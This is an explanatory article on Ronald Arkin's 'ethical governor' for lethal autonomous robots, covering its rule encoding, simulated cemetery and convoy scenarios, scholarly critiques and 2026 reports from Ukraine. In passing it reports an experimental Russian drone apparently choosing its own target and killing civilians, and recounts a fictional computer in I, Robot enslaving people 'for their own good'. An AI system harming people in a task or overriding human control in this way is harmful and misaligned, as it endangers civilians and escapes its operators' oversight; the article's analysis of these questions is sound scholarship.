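# Built-in ethical governors for lethal autonomous robots, and whether an armed machine can bear restricted responsibility

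## What the proposal is and where it came from

An ethical governor is software that sits between an armed robot's decision to fire and its weapons, and blocks any lethal action that breaks rules taken from the laws of war or the mission's orders. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known one, and in 2009 his group published a prototype that runs in simulation. In one test scenario, a robot aircraft looking for enemy forces to destroy finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside the zone where the aircraft has authority to attack, its sensors have identified them, and its control software issues the command to fire. The governor detects that the command breaks a rule protecting cultural landmarks, a class in which the designers included cemeteries. It blocks the command, and the aircraft continues its mission.

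Arkin intended the component for lethal autonomous robots, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The debate over his design is about whether rules built into such a machine can keep its attacks lawful, and who is responsible for a wrongful killing if they do not. Some writers also ask whether the machine itself could bear a limited part of that responsibility.

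### The Army grant

Arkin proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. He spent the first year on an opinion survey, the second on design, and the third on building and testing a prototype. Arkin told the magazine that the idea had been "a hard sell". He had raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting and was surprised that nobody ridiculed him. The grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the Defense Department, and he thought this might reflect how much the department cared about the subject.

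His case to the military was partly practical. Breaches of the laws of war bring criminal charges, hurt troops' morale and turn local people against an army. He argued that armies train their soldiers in the law for these reasons, and should hold their robots to it for the same reasons.

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army Research Office, summarises a survey of what roboticists, policymakers, military people and the general public would accept. Of the respondents, 56% objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, in open warfare as well as in covert operations. Two-thirds wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical, which is close to what a governor would do. The typical respondent was an American or Western European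 man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, and only 11% of the participants were women. We can therefore learn little from the survey about the public at large, though the objection to killing by robots is more striking in a group that liked them.

In the same report, Arkin called the software part of the project an artificial "conscience." He hoped it would lead to robots that act more humanely than people do under great stress, warn commanders in the field about the ethical consequences of a planned action, and build accountability into the machine from the start. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin described the work as "very preliminary" and listed unsolved problems, including how to build software that can tell a combatant from a noncombatant. The governor's design assumes that this ability exists. The robot's sensors supply an identification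 with a degree of certainty attached, and the governor applies its rules to that. All the demonstrations ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulation program, so they could show that the rules worked as written but not that a real aircraft's sensors would detect what the simulated ones did.

### Why it is called a governor

The name "governor" comes from the steam engine. James Watt fitted his engines with a mechanical governor, a pair of weighted arms that spun with the engine. When the engine ran too fast, the arms swung outward and partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, they dropped and let more steam in. This kept the engine within a safe range of speed without an operator at the valve. Arkin regarded the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into actions as a kind of engine too, one to be kept within ethical limits instead of a speed limit.

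The comparison fits one feature of the design well. Watt's governor was a separate device attached to the engine, and Arkin's is a separate component attached to the robot's controller, which could in principle be of almost any kind. It fits less well in another respect. A steam governor adjusts the flow by degrees, whereas the ethical governor's basic act is to let a lethal command through or to replace it with something non-lethal. (It can also change the choice of weapon and the point of release to reduce civilian harm, which is nearer to what Watt's device did.)

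Arkin's group described the governor as a deliberate bottleneck. Every lethal command has to pass through it, but other commands do not, so the robot can move, navigate and observe at full speed but cannot shoot until the governor has checked the command. The governor uses the same sensor data as the software that proposed the attack. It can catch an attack that breaks a rule, but if the sensor data misidentifies a farmer as a soldier, the governor will too unless other intelligence corrects the error.

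### The legal terms

The governor's rules draw on ideas that have settled meanings in law and in the ethics of war.

- The laws of war are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. They forbid, for example, an attack on a civilian hospital that is caring for the sick and wounded.
- Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. A commander might forbid aircraft to attack outside a marked zone, even where the laws of war would allow it.
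- Discrimination is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives; lawyers also call it distinction. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at the bus behind it.
- Proportionality is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. An army may not flatten a full apartment building to kill one sentry on the roof.
- Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Shelling a bridge that carries the enemy's ammunition can meet this test, and burning a village after the enemy has left it cannot.
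- Double effect is a principle from moral philosophy under which an attacker may cause harm that he foresees but does not intend, provided that the harm is not his means to the goal and is not excessive. A crew that bombs an arms factory, knowing that a watchman next door may die, can satisfy it; a crew that bombs the workers' homes to frighten them cannot.

Arkin replaced the usual principle of double effect with the philosopher Michael Walzer's stricter principle of double intention, which also requires the attacker to try to reduce civilian harm and to accept some sacrifice in doing so. His prototype represented military necessity as a number from 1 to 5 for how important a target is, which is much narrower than the legal idea.

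In the cemetery case, the soldiers at the funeral were combatants, and the aircraft had identified them as such. An attack would have passed the test of discrimination, but a rule about the place prevented it.

### What autonomy means for a weapon

Roboticists mean something more modest by "autonomy" than philosophers, who usually reserve the word for agents with free will who can answer morally for what they do. In his chapter in UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin explains it as handing decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance. For weapons, he adopted a definition under which a system is autonomous if it can choose a target and fire without a human starting or confirming the attack. People still decide a great deal, since a commander gives the robot its mission as he would give one to a soldier.

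In its directive on autonomy in weapons, the US Defense Department similarly asks whether a system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a comparable characterisation, covering weapons that identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating them.

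Much of the argument about control concerns what a human does between activating a weapon and its firing. A human "in the loop" approves each attack, as the crew of a remotely piloted drone does. A human "on the loop" watches while the weapon selects and attacks targets, and can stop it. If the human does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has failed or there are only seconds to react, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but a supervised weapon does. Some weapons have no human in either role once they are launched. Arkin gave lost communications and the growing speed of combat as reasons why armies would move away from approving each shot. A governor would put a check inside the machine where human approval used to be.

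### The four parts of the design

The governor is one part of a larger architecture, and Arkin meant the parts to work together.

- The ethical governor checks each lethal action after the robot's controller has proposed it, and suppresses those that break the rules.
- Ethical behavioural control builds the limits into the robot's behaviours from the outset, so that the controller produces fewer unlawful proposals in the first place.
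- The ethical adapter changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong, using a computed quantity that Arkin modelled on guilt.
- The responsibility advisor, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, presented in prototype, tells operators before a mission what they are taking responsibility for and records their acceptance.

Arkin's final report lists prototypes of the governor, the adapter and the advisor, but includes ethical behavioural control only as a design recommendation. His group deliberately left it out of the cemetery scenario and gave the aircraft a controller that tried to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. An aircraft in service would presumably have both ethical behavioural control and a governor.

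People often call the governor's rules "hard-wired", meaning that the designers fix them and the robot cannot change them by learning. A robot that learned it could destroy more targets by ignoring hospitals, for example, could not delete the rule about hospitals. People can edit the rules, however, because they are entries in a database rather than part of the circuitry. The laws of war are kept in a long-term store, where a change needs the permission of two people, and the rules of engagement for the current mission are kept in a short-term store. Each rule also has a marker that switches it on or off, so staff can fit the set to a mission and operators can override a rule.

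So the protection guards against a machine that drifts away from its instructions, but not against authorised people who write bad ones. The adapter complicates this a little, because its purpose is to change how the robot behaves after a violation, and Arkin counted the safe adaptation of the rules among his unsolved problems.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, mostly to defend against incoming fire. The American Phalanx gun shoots at missiles approaching a ship, and Israel's Trophy system does the same job for tanks. Arkin's 2017 chapter cites a count of at least 30 countries that had human-supervised weapons of this kind in service or in development. A warship's defenses seldom have difficulty telling an approaching missile from a civilian. Arkin designed the governor for weapons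 that search for targets on land, where that distinction is harder to make. Most of the recent evidence about those weapons comes from Ukraine.

That evidence is mixed. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and engage targets on its own, according to The Decoder's 2026 report *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Software there mostly steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a human has already chosen. This raises the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, because the drone no longer depends on a stable radio link or a highly skilled pilot. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone operator, gave a similar account in an interview relayed in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати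 ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He said that the operator marks the target, that the drone can finish the attack if jamming cuts the link, and that all systems now deployed keep a human in the loop to a significant degree.

In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has yet proved this. A Russian strike that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on an investigation by *The New York Times*, operators had sent the drone towards a particular gas station. The Ukrainian officials and specialists who studied the wreckage believe the drone then chose the final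 target itself.

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* gives the grounds for that view. Ukrainian specialists noticed that the drones had no antennas for remote control, but this is weak evidence because a drone on a pre-programmed route would not need any. The stronger evidence was an unencrypted computer module containing pictures of terrain and code. The specialists concluded from it that its makers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. These findings come from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians, if the findings are confirmed.

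McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia has configured a drone called the V2U to select and attack targets without an operator. McAuliffe added that humans still generally choose the targets in this war and that drones like it make up a small share of those in use.

There is little reason to think that any of these weapons carries a governor of Arkin's kind. The CSIS study describes deployed software for reconnaissance, target recognition and navigation, but not for checking actions against the laws of war. The reported findings from the Russian module concern recognising objects and attacking them. Arkin did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use his design. He told Communications of the ACM that he had handed in the project and that one gets little or no feedback in such cases. In 2017 he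 still thought the whole field was in the early stages of basic research and that use in battle was likely a decade or two away.

No treaty on autonomous weapons requires anyone to install an ethical governor. In November 2026 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty and left experts to recommend the instrument's legal status.

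## Turning the laws of war into rules a machine can apply

A governor can only enforce rules that software can check, so its builders need a precise statement of what it must prevent and a way to encode legal rules so that a program can tell when an attack would break them. Arkin's group produced both for the prototype. Critics doubt that the laws of war can be translated faithfully into such rules, some because of how the law is worded and others because it is hard to get a machine to identify the relevant facts.

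### The governor's task as a formula

Arkin wrote the aim in the notation of set theory:

∀ρ: ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

In words, no response that the robot produces may belong to the set of unethical lethal responses. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of lecture slides that quotes Arkin's 2009 book, sets out the terms behind it:

- ρ, the Greek letter rho, is the robot's overall response once its controller has combined all its behaviours. "Fire a missile at the convoy" is one possible ρ, and "turn left" is another.
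- P_lethal is the set of all lethal responses that the robot could produce.
- C is the full set of rules, and c_k is a single rule within it, such as the ban on attacking hospitals.
- P_l-ethical contains the lethal responses that satisfy C in every situation the robot can tell apart from others. P_l-unethical contains the remaining lethal responses.
- ∅ is the null response, which means doing nothing.

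When a proposed response falls in P_l-unethical, the governor replaces it with ∅. At the cemetery, the governor replaced ρ, the command to fire, with ∅.

The robot's sensors output a pair, (p, λ), for each thing they detect, where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the degree of certainty. Before a mission, staff set a threshold, τ, for each class. Suppose the threshold for "combatant" is 0.9. If the sensors classify a figure as a combatant with a certainty of 0.8, the robot may not fire at him. If the certainty is 0.95, the controller may propose an attack, and the governor then checks the proposal against its rules.

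The formula's guarantee is only as good as the list of rules, C, because a response counts as "ethical" if it satisfies C. If C had no rule about dams and the robot had orders to attack troops standing on one above a village, the attack would count as ethical. The prototype estimates civilian harm separately, but it uses each weapon's blast radius, so it would miss the harm from a flood.

A robot that never fires would satisfy the formula. This is consistent with what Arkin wanted, which was for the governor to restrain the robot while the reasons for shooting came from the mission's orders.

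### How the prototype stores a rule

Each rule in the prototype is a record with seven fields. The table gives each field's purpose and the entry that Arkin's group made in it for the rule that protected the cemetery.

| Field | Purpose | Entry for the cultural-property rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition of lethal force or an obligation to use it | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
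| Active | Switches the rule on or off for the mission | Active |
| Short description | Gives people a label | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | States the legal rule in ordinary language | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Classification | Groups rules under military necessity, proportionality, discrimination, double intention or "other" | Not shown in the published example |
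| Logical form | States the condition in a form that software can evaluate | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The governor acts on the type, the active marker and the logical form, and it uses the classification to process the rules in groups. The origin and the two descriptions are for people, so that if the governor blocks an attack, an operator can read which rule stopped it and where that rule came from.

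Nothing in the record ensures that a rule's description matches its logical form. A military lawyer could approve the wording without noticing that the logical expression forbids something different, as it does in the cultural-property rule.

### What changes between the law and the expression

The designers first reduced the law to a sentence that bans attacks on cultural property. They then chose two true-or-false statements that the robot's software could evaluate and that together identify the forbidden attacks. "TargetDiscriminated" is true when the robot has identified its target with enough certainty. "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" is true when the target is near a cultural landmark. Because the record's type is "prohibition", the governor blocks the attack if both statements are true, as they were at the cemetery.

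The law protects a building, but the expression protects an area around it. The expression would rule out attacking soldiers camped in a field beside a chapel, even with a weapon precise enough to leave the chapel untouched. Somebody also has to decide how many metres count as "near", since the legal sentence gives no figure. The sentence doesn't mention cemeteries either, so the designers were interpreting the law, though sensibly, when they included them.

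The expression also leaves out exceptions. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property lets a commander waive protection where military necessity imperatively requires it. A commander whose troops were under fire from a gunner in a bell tower would have to judge whether the situation met that standard. The expression doesn't allow for that judgement, so the governor would block the attack however many soldiers the gunner was killing.

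The first half of the expression, "TargetDiscriminated", is false if the robot has not identified its target, and this makes the whole expression false. The cultural-property rule alone would then permit an attack on an unidentified figure beside a cathedral. The prototype avoids this only because it checks the certainty of identification separately.

Except for the last one, these changes mostly make the robot hold its fire where the law might allow an attack, and an army could accept that. But a designer now decides what "cultural property" and "near" mean in every future case, long before anyone has seen the place where the robot will apply the rule.

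### Deontic logic in the design, propositional logic in the prototype

Arkin's design refers to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. This logic has symbols for "it is obligatory that" and "it is forbidden that", so a program can use it to reason about duties. For example, a program can derive from "it is forbidden to attack the hospital" that it is obligatory not to attack it, and then detect that an order to attack the hospital conflicts with this duty.

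The prototype used propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with words such as AND, OR and NOT. This logic has no symbol for "forbidden", so the cultural-property rule is marked as a prohibition only in its type field, outside the logical expression. The program can check an attack against a list of rules this way, but it can't work out that two rules conflict, so the designers had it check the rules in a fixed order, with prohibitions first.

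Propositional logic also cannot express "any" or "every". A soldier's manual can forbid attacking any person who has surrendered, but the prototype needs a ready-made statement about the present target, and another part of the software has to determine whether that statement is true.

Arkin's group pointed out that a more sophisticated reasoning engine could replace the one in the prototype. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, again describes the laws of war as prohibitions, permissions and obligations that deontic logic can formalise. Laws that can be expressed in this logic may still be hard to translate into it, and Arkin did not think the translation was easy. A passage from his 2007 technical report, reproduced in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), lists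 turning the law into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems" that remained.

### Long-term and short-term memory

The laws of war go into long-term memory and the mission's orders into short-term memory because they change at different rates. Treaties rarely change, and nobody should be able to drop the ban on attacking hospitals because it becomes inconvenient during an operation, so changing long-term memory requires two people's permission. The zone in which an aircraft may attack can change from one day to the next, and staff need to be able to redraw it quickly. In their paper on the responsibility advisor, Arkin and colleagues add a safeguard by having the advisor notify operators of any change to the rules.

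The design stores obligations to use force only in short-term memory. The laws of war forbid many attacks but require none, so a rule such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" has to come from the robot's commanders.

Different armies would store different legal rules in a governor's long-term memory. In the paper for DARPA, Arkin and colleagues count 196 states that have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but 174, 169 and 79 that have joined the three later protocols, respectively. Two allies on the same battlefield might therefore have governors with different rules, even if their engineers made no mistakes.

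### Which rules are easy to encode

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, compares computer rules with legal rules. A typical computer instruction is to write a 0 and move on if the machine reads a 1. It specifies an exact condition and action, and anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. Some legal rules are nearly this precise, but others are so abstract that applying them takes a good deal of judgement.

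Rules about fixed places are the easiest to encode. Software can check that a target lies inside the mission's boundaries by comparing two sets of coordinates. It can do much the same for a hospital or a museum on a list of protected sites. These rules fail when the list is wrong. If doctors moved into a school last week and nobody updated the list, the robot will treat the building as a school, or as a building with no special status.

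Rules about people are harder, because a person's legal status can depend on what he is doing. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the duty of discrimination also protects combatants who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. The robot therefore has to detect when a soldier who was a lawful target a minute earlier is surrendering.

A rule for surrender is easy to write. Under the prototype's procedure, the robot treats a target who has surrendered or is wounded as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner. The difficulty is establishing that he has surrendered. He may wave a shirt, drop his rifle or climb out of a tank with his arms raised, and he may be too far away for the robot to hear him. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) called recognizing surrender a profound problem for autonomous weapons that few people had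 studied.

Civilians can also change status, because they lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer is a lawful target while he fires a mortar, but lawyers disagree about how long he remains one after he returns to his field. Schieman mentions unmarked vehicles, which fighters have often used to recover weapons and intelligence from the site of an attack. The driver of a van that pulls up beside wounded men may want to collect their rifles or take the men to hospital, and a list of protected places would not help the robot decide what to do. Rules of engagement are meant to balance the demands of the mission against humanitarian concern in such cases.

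The hardest rules for a machine to apply are those whose wording requires a judgement. The rule of proportionality, for example, does not define "excessive" with a number. Schieman discusses the duty to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. This rule could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. What counts as reasonable can also vary between communities, since people judge it partly by local norms. An engineer can replace such a word with a number, as Arkin's group did for proportionality, but choosing the number means making a moral decision that the treaty left open.

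Some rules also depend on other rules. Schieman gives the example of the ban on perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to kill the soldiers who come forward to accept. Applying the ban requires knowing which signs and conditions other parts of the law protect. The prototype evaluates each record's expression on its own, and one record cannot refer to another, so its designers would have to work out the connections themselves and write the results into each expression.

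Arkin answered part of this in an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation. He maintained that the law is clear about what is acceptable, and that the hard part, for people as well as robots, is understanding the situation through the fog of war. This describes surrender well, since the rule is plain but the evidence is often unclear. It is less convincing for "excessive" and "reasonable", because two officers could agree on every fact about a planned strike, including the number of civilians it would probably kill, and still disagree about whether that number was excessive. Arkin seems to concede some of this in his later paper for DARPA, which leaves the baseline for legal compliance to a military lawyer.

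### Too rigid or too open

Suppose that the engineers have settled on a set of rules. They still have to decide how much freedom the machine should have in interpreting them. Arvan (2018), in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argued that every available answer is bad. The argument is about AI in general, but it applies to armed robots. It takes the form of a trilemma:

- If the designers fix the meaning of each term, the machine will apply the rules mechanically and do things that most people find wrong.
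- If they let the machine interpret the terms, they run into the fact that people disagree about the right interpretation, and the machine may find loopholes that justify terrible acts.
- If the machine learns the meanings from human behaviour, it will probably pick up human failings and may magnify them.

Arvan illustrates the first two with the film *I, Robot*. A robot following a strict rule about preventing harm saves a detective instead of a child in a car crash, because his chance of survival is slightly higher. The detective is horrified. Later, the film's central computer interprets its duty not to harm humans as a duty to protect humanity, and sends an army of robots to enslave people for their own good.

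The governor uses the first option. Its rules have fixed meanings that the robot cannot reinterpret, which prevents the film's second disaster but makes the governor rigid in the way Arvan describes. The worst that an overly strict prohibition can do, however, is stop the robot from firing. That may be serious if the robot was protecting a village from attack, but it will not make the robot kill anyone. The detective's robot, by contrast, had to choose whom to save, and any rigid rule would have led it to choose badly in some cases.

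The objection is stronger against obligations and overly narrow prohibitions. An obligation such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" needs a fixed definition of a convoy. If the definition is "three or more enemy military vehicles moving together", it will include a column driving towards the robot's own side to surrender. The crews could then be saved only if there were a separate prohibition and the robot recognised that they were surrendering.

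Arvan thinks that people work out what a moral principle requires by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another, and that a machine built to do the same might eventually do it better. A governor of Arkin's kind cannot do this, so its designers and their lawyers have to do it before the mission starts.

### The frame problem

Even a well-written rule is useless if the robot cannot identify which facts are relevant. Philosophers call this the frame problem. *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015) applies it to Arkin's governor, using philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about a robot that must fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it.

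The battery is on a wagon, so the first robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is also on the wagon and explodes. The engineers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions before it moves. It deduces that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is still deducing facts of this kind when the bomb goes off. The third robot can sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but it spends all its time listing the irrelevant ones, and the bomb destroys the battery again.

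Klincewicz argued that a robot with an ethical governor would fail in the same way. If it tries to consider every possible lethal consequence of an attack, it will sit idle, whereas a human soldier knows when to stop thinking. If it does not, it will act rashly, like the first robot, and kill civilians or break the law in some other way.

Klincewicz thinks it is too optimistic to assume that the governor can avoid considering everything by running through a short list of IF–THEN rules, even though a computer can do that almost instantly. In one of Arkin's test scenarios, the aircraft "encounters" and "discriminates" an enemy convoy near a hospital, and the governor "assesses" whether an attack is permissible. Klincewicz thinks these verbs leave out the difficult steps. Before any rule can apply, the system has to connect symbols such as "convoy" and "hospital" to objects on the ground, and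 search a very large range of possibilities for the facts that matter.

The reply does resolve half of the dilemma. A governor of Arkin's kind will not freeze, because its designers have decided in advance which facts count. In the cemetery case, these included whether the target had been identified, whether it was inside the attack zone and whether it was near a cultural landmark. But the governor could still act rashly, like Dennett's first robot. If a fuel depot stands behind the target and no rule or harm estimate covers fuel depots, the depot will not affect the governor's decision. A human pilot who saw the tanks might hold his fire even without a rule about them.

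Part of Klincewicz's case is out of date. He thought the frame problem might affect only programs that reason with symbols and rules, and in 2015 he regarded the alternatives, such as networks that work by statistical association, as little more than a promise. Schieman has since pointed to major advances in image recognition and language processing, which are directly relevant to connecting a word like "hospital" to a building. But the governor itself still reasons with symbols and rules, so better vision would give it more reliable facts but would not help it determine which further facts to look for. Klincewicz also admitted that philosophers disagree about how to state the frame problem and even about whether it exists. He asked sceptics to take Dennett's story as an illustration of how far such software is from common sense, and the story serves that purpose well enough.

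Finally, he concluded that software able to solve these problems would be a security risk. It would be enormously complex, and complex software has more bugs, which enemies can use to hijack a weapon. One defence would be to cut the robot's communications so that nobody could reach it, but he thought this would limit such weapons to stable and predictable battlefields, such as a desert or the open sea.

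### Restricting the robot to narrow settings

For ethical reasons, some researchers would limit armed robots from the start to narrow and specific tasks, such as taking a building, where few of the laws of war come into play. They would not try to build a robot that can apply all of those laws everywhere. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* describes this approach, called bounded morality, and credits it to Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit.

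Hellström's example is the Phalanx gun, which fires automatically only within a predefined "kill box" that civilians may not enter. Inside the box, the gun hardly needs to distinguish civilians from combatants. It therefore doesn't need most of the rules that are difficult to encode, or many of the facts that a designer might forget to list.

People still have to judge whether an area is empty of civilians, but they do it when they draw the box, and they must then keep the area empty. This is much easier around a warship than in a town, where some residents will be too old or ill to leave and others will not have heard the order. An area with no civilians may also contain enemy soldiers who want to surrender, so at least one of the hard rules still applies.

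Arkin's simulations show that limiting where a robot can fire does not by itself remove the need for difficult rules. His aircraft could attack only inside two marked kill zones, but one contained the cemetery and the other a hospital and a crowded apartment building. A kill box in Hellström's sense would have excluded all three places.

Hellström expected bounded morality and kill boxes to be of limited value once armies had advanced mobile robots, because a robot that moves freely has to act in many different situations, including some that nobody has seen before. For example, a robot that has cleared one building may need to cross a street with people in it to reach the next. An army could forbid the robot to fire on the way, but would then lose much of the benefit of its mobility.

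He did not think this was a reason to give up on governors. The first moral frameworks for robots would be primitive compared with the rules we use to judge people in war, but he thought it would be highly immoral to build machines that make life-and-death decisions without any moral framework.

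## How the governor decides whether to permit fire

Once the rules are in memory, the governor applies them each time the robot's controller proposes a lethal action. The 2009 prototype first turns information about the scene into true-or-false statements and tests its rules against them. Arkin's group published two worked scenarios, the funeral in the cemetery and an attack on a convoy near a hospital. In both, the aircraft has already identified the enemy correctly.

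### How a proposal passes through the software

Suppose that the controller proposes to attack a group of soldiers. Six parts of the software handle the proposal before a weapon can fire.

1. The evidence generator takes in the proposal, the sensor data, the boundaries of the mission area and any outside intelligence. It produces statements such as "the target is within the kill zone".
2. The evidence blackboard holds these statements so that the rest of the governor can use them. The software works them out afresh for every new proposal, since the target or the robot may have moved.
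3. The constraint marshaller fetches the active rules from long-term and short-term memory.
4. The constraint interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp, matches the statements to the rules and works out which rules have true conditions.
5. The collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm to civilians.
6. The lethality permitter sits between the controller and the weapons. If it receives a suppression message, it replaces the attack with something non-lethal. In the simulation, the aircraft simply carried on with its mission.

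When the governor blocks an attack, it sends the robot's planning software the rule that caused the block, so that the robot or its commander can look for another way to proceed.

### The conditions for firing

An attack has to meet five conditions, which the prototype checks in this order:

1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military necessity for it, and a person has accepted responsibility.
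2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. Every prohibition is false, which means that the attack breaks none of them.
4. At least one obligation is true, which means that the mission's orders require an attack on this target.
5. The expected harm to civilians is acceptable, given how important the target is.

Any failure blocks the attack. One true prohibition is enough, and no obligation can outweigh it.

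The fourth condition makes the governor stricter than the law. A soldier may lawfully fire at an enemy truck that nobody has specifically ordered him to destroy. If a robot's orders cover only convoys and tanks, the governor will block an attack on a lone truck, even on an empty road. Despite its name, an obligation in the prototype is one more permission that an attack needs. It can't make the robot fire, because the governor only examines attacks that the controller proposes.

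Oddly, the governor checks whether the target has surrendered or is wounded only after a prohibition has blocked the attack. A surrendering soldier is therefore safe only if an active prohibition covers him and the evidence generator has produced a statement that he is surrendering. Without both, the governor treats him as an identified enemy and never checks whether he has surrendered.

The published outline of the procedure also had a gap at the fifth condition. It went straight from minimising harm to engaging the target, with no instruction for cases where every option was too harmful. According to the accompanying text, the governor should then block the attack, so the gap was probably in the outline and not in the software. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) contains a corrected version with an explicit instruction not to engage.

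### The funeral

The cemetery scenario, which Arkin's group based loosely on a real event, ends at the third condition. The aircraft flies a fixed route and is authorised to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. When it finds the funeral, the evidence generator produces four relevant statements: the target is in a kill zone, the aircraft has identified it, it is near a cultural landmark, and it is a gathering of troops.

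The first two conditions hold. The interpreter then tests the prohibitions and finds that both halves of the cultural-property rule are true. It sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, and the aircraft holds its fire. The governor never checks whether the orders require an attack on the soldiers or how many civilians an attack might harm.

The target's importance doesn't matter here, because it only affects how much harm the governor will allow under the fifth condition. The governor would still have refused permission to fire if the enemy's commander-in-chief had been among the mourners. Arkin wanted prohibitions to work this way. An army could therefore kill the commander there only by changing the rule or having an operator override it.

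### The convoy and the taxi

In the second scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a stationary taxi is to the south. The controller proposes an attack. No prohibition is true at this point, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true, so the decision depends on the expected harm.

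The estimator starts with the most effective weapon against the target and tries different release points. For each one, it calculates the areas in which the explosion would damage buildings, kill combatants and kill noncombatants. It rejects any release point that would break a prohibition, for example by damaging the hospital. It then picks the remaining point with the least expected harm and checks that harm against the following table. Necessity runs from 1 for the least important targets to 5 for the most important.

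| Military necessity | Most collateral damage that the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's group said that these values were purely hypothetical, so the table is not a proposal for how much harm an army should accept.

The mission had a necessity level of 2, which permits low collateral damage at most. This ruled out damage to the apartment building. The estimator found a release point from which a bomb would destroy the convoy and leave both buildings undamaged, but none that removed the danger to the taxi. The governor permitted the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

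The prototype protected the cemetery more strictly than the hospital. The cultural-property rule, which covered the cemetery, forbade attacking anyone near a landmark, whatever the weapon. The hospital rule allowed an attack nearby as long as the blast didn't damage the hospital. This difference doesn't come from the Geneva Conventions and seems to result from how the designers wrote the two rules.

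Arkin's group also changed its description of the necessity level, from "relatively low" to "moderate" in the convoy scenario. This didn't affect the simulation's result because the program used the number 2. But an officer who thinks of a target as moderately important might well enter a 3, which would permit medium damage and could have put the apartment building at risk. The table also gives no number of deaths to separate "low" from "medium" damage, so two officers could use it in good faith and permit very different attacks.

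The estimator stops searching once it finds an acceptable release point for a weapon, so it tries a less effective weapon only if the first one breaks a prohibition or causes too much harm. In the taxi example, the aircraft also carried missiles with a much smaller blast than the bomb, though they were less likely to destroy the convoy. Because the bomb passed, the estimator did not check whether a missile would have spared the people in the taxi. This fits poorly with the principle of double intention, under which an attacker should accept some sacrifice to reduce civilian harm. A search that compared every weapon before choosing would fit it better, although someone would still have to decide how much chance of success to give up for each life saved.

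### Choosing a weapon and deciding whether to attack

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thinks a program like this solves only the easy part of proportionality. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he separated choosing the least harmful weapon from the harder problem of deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software, called "bugsplat", for choosing the weapon. In his example of a strike near a school with 200 children in it, the software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200, but this doesn't tell the commander whether any strike is justified.

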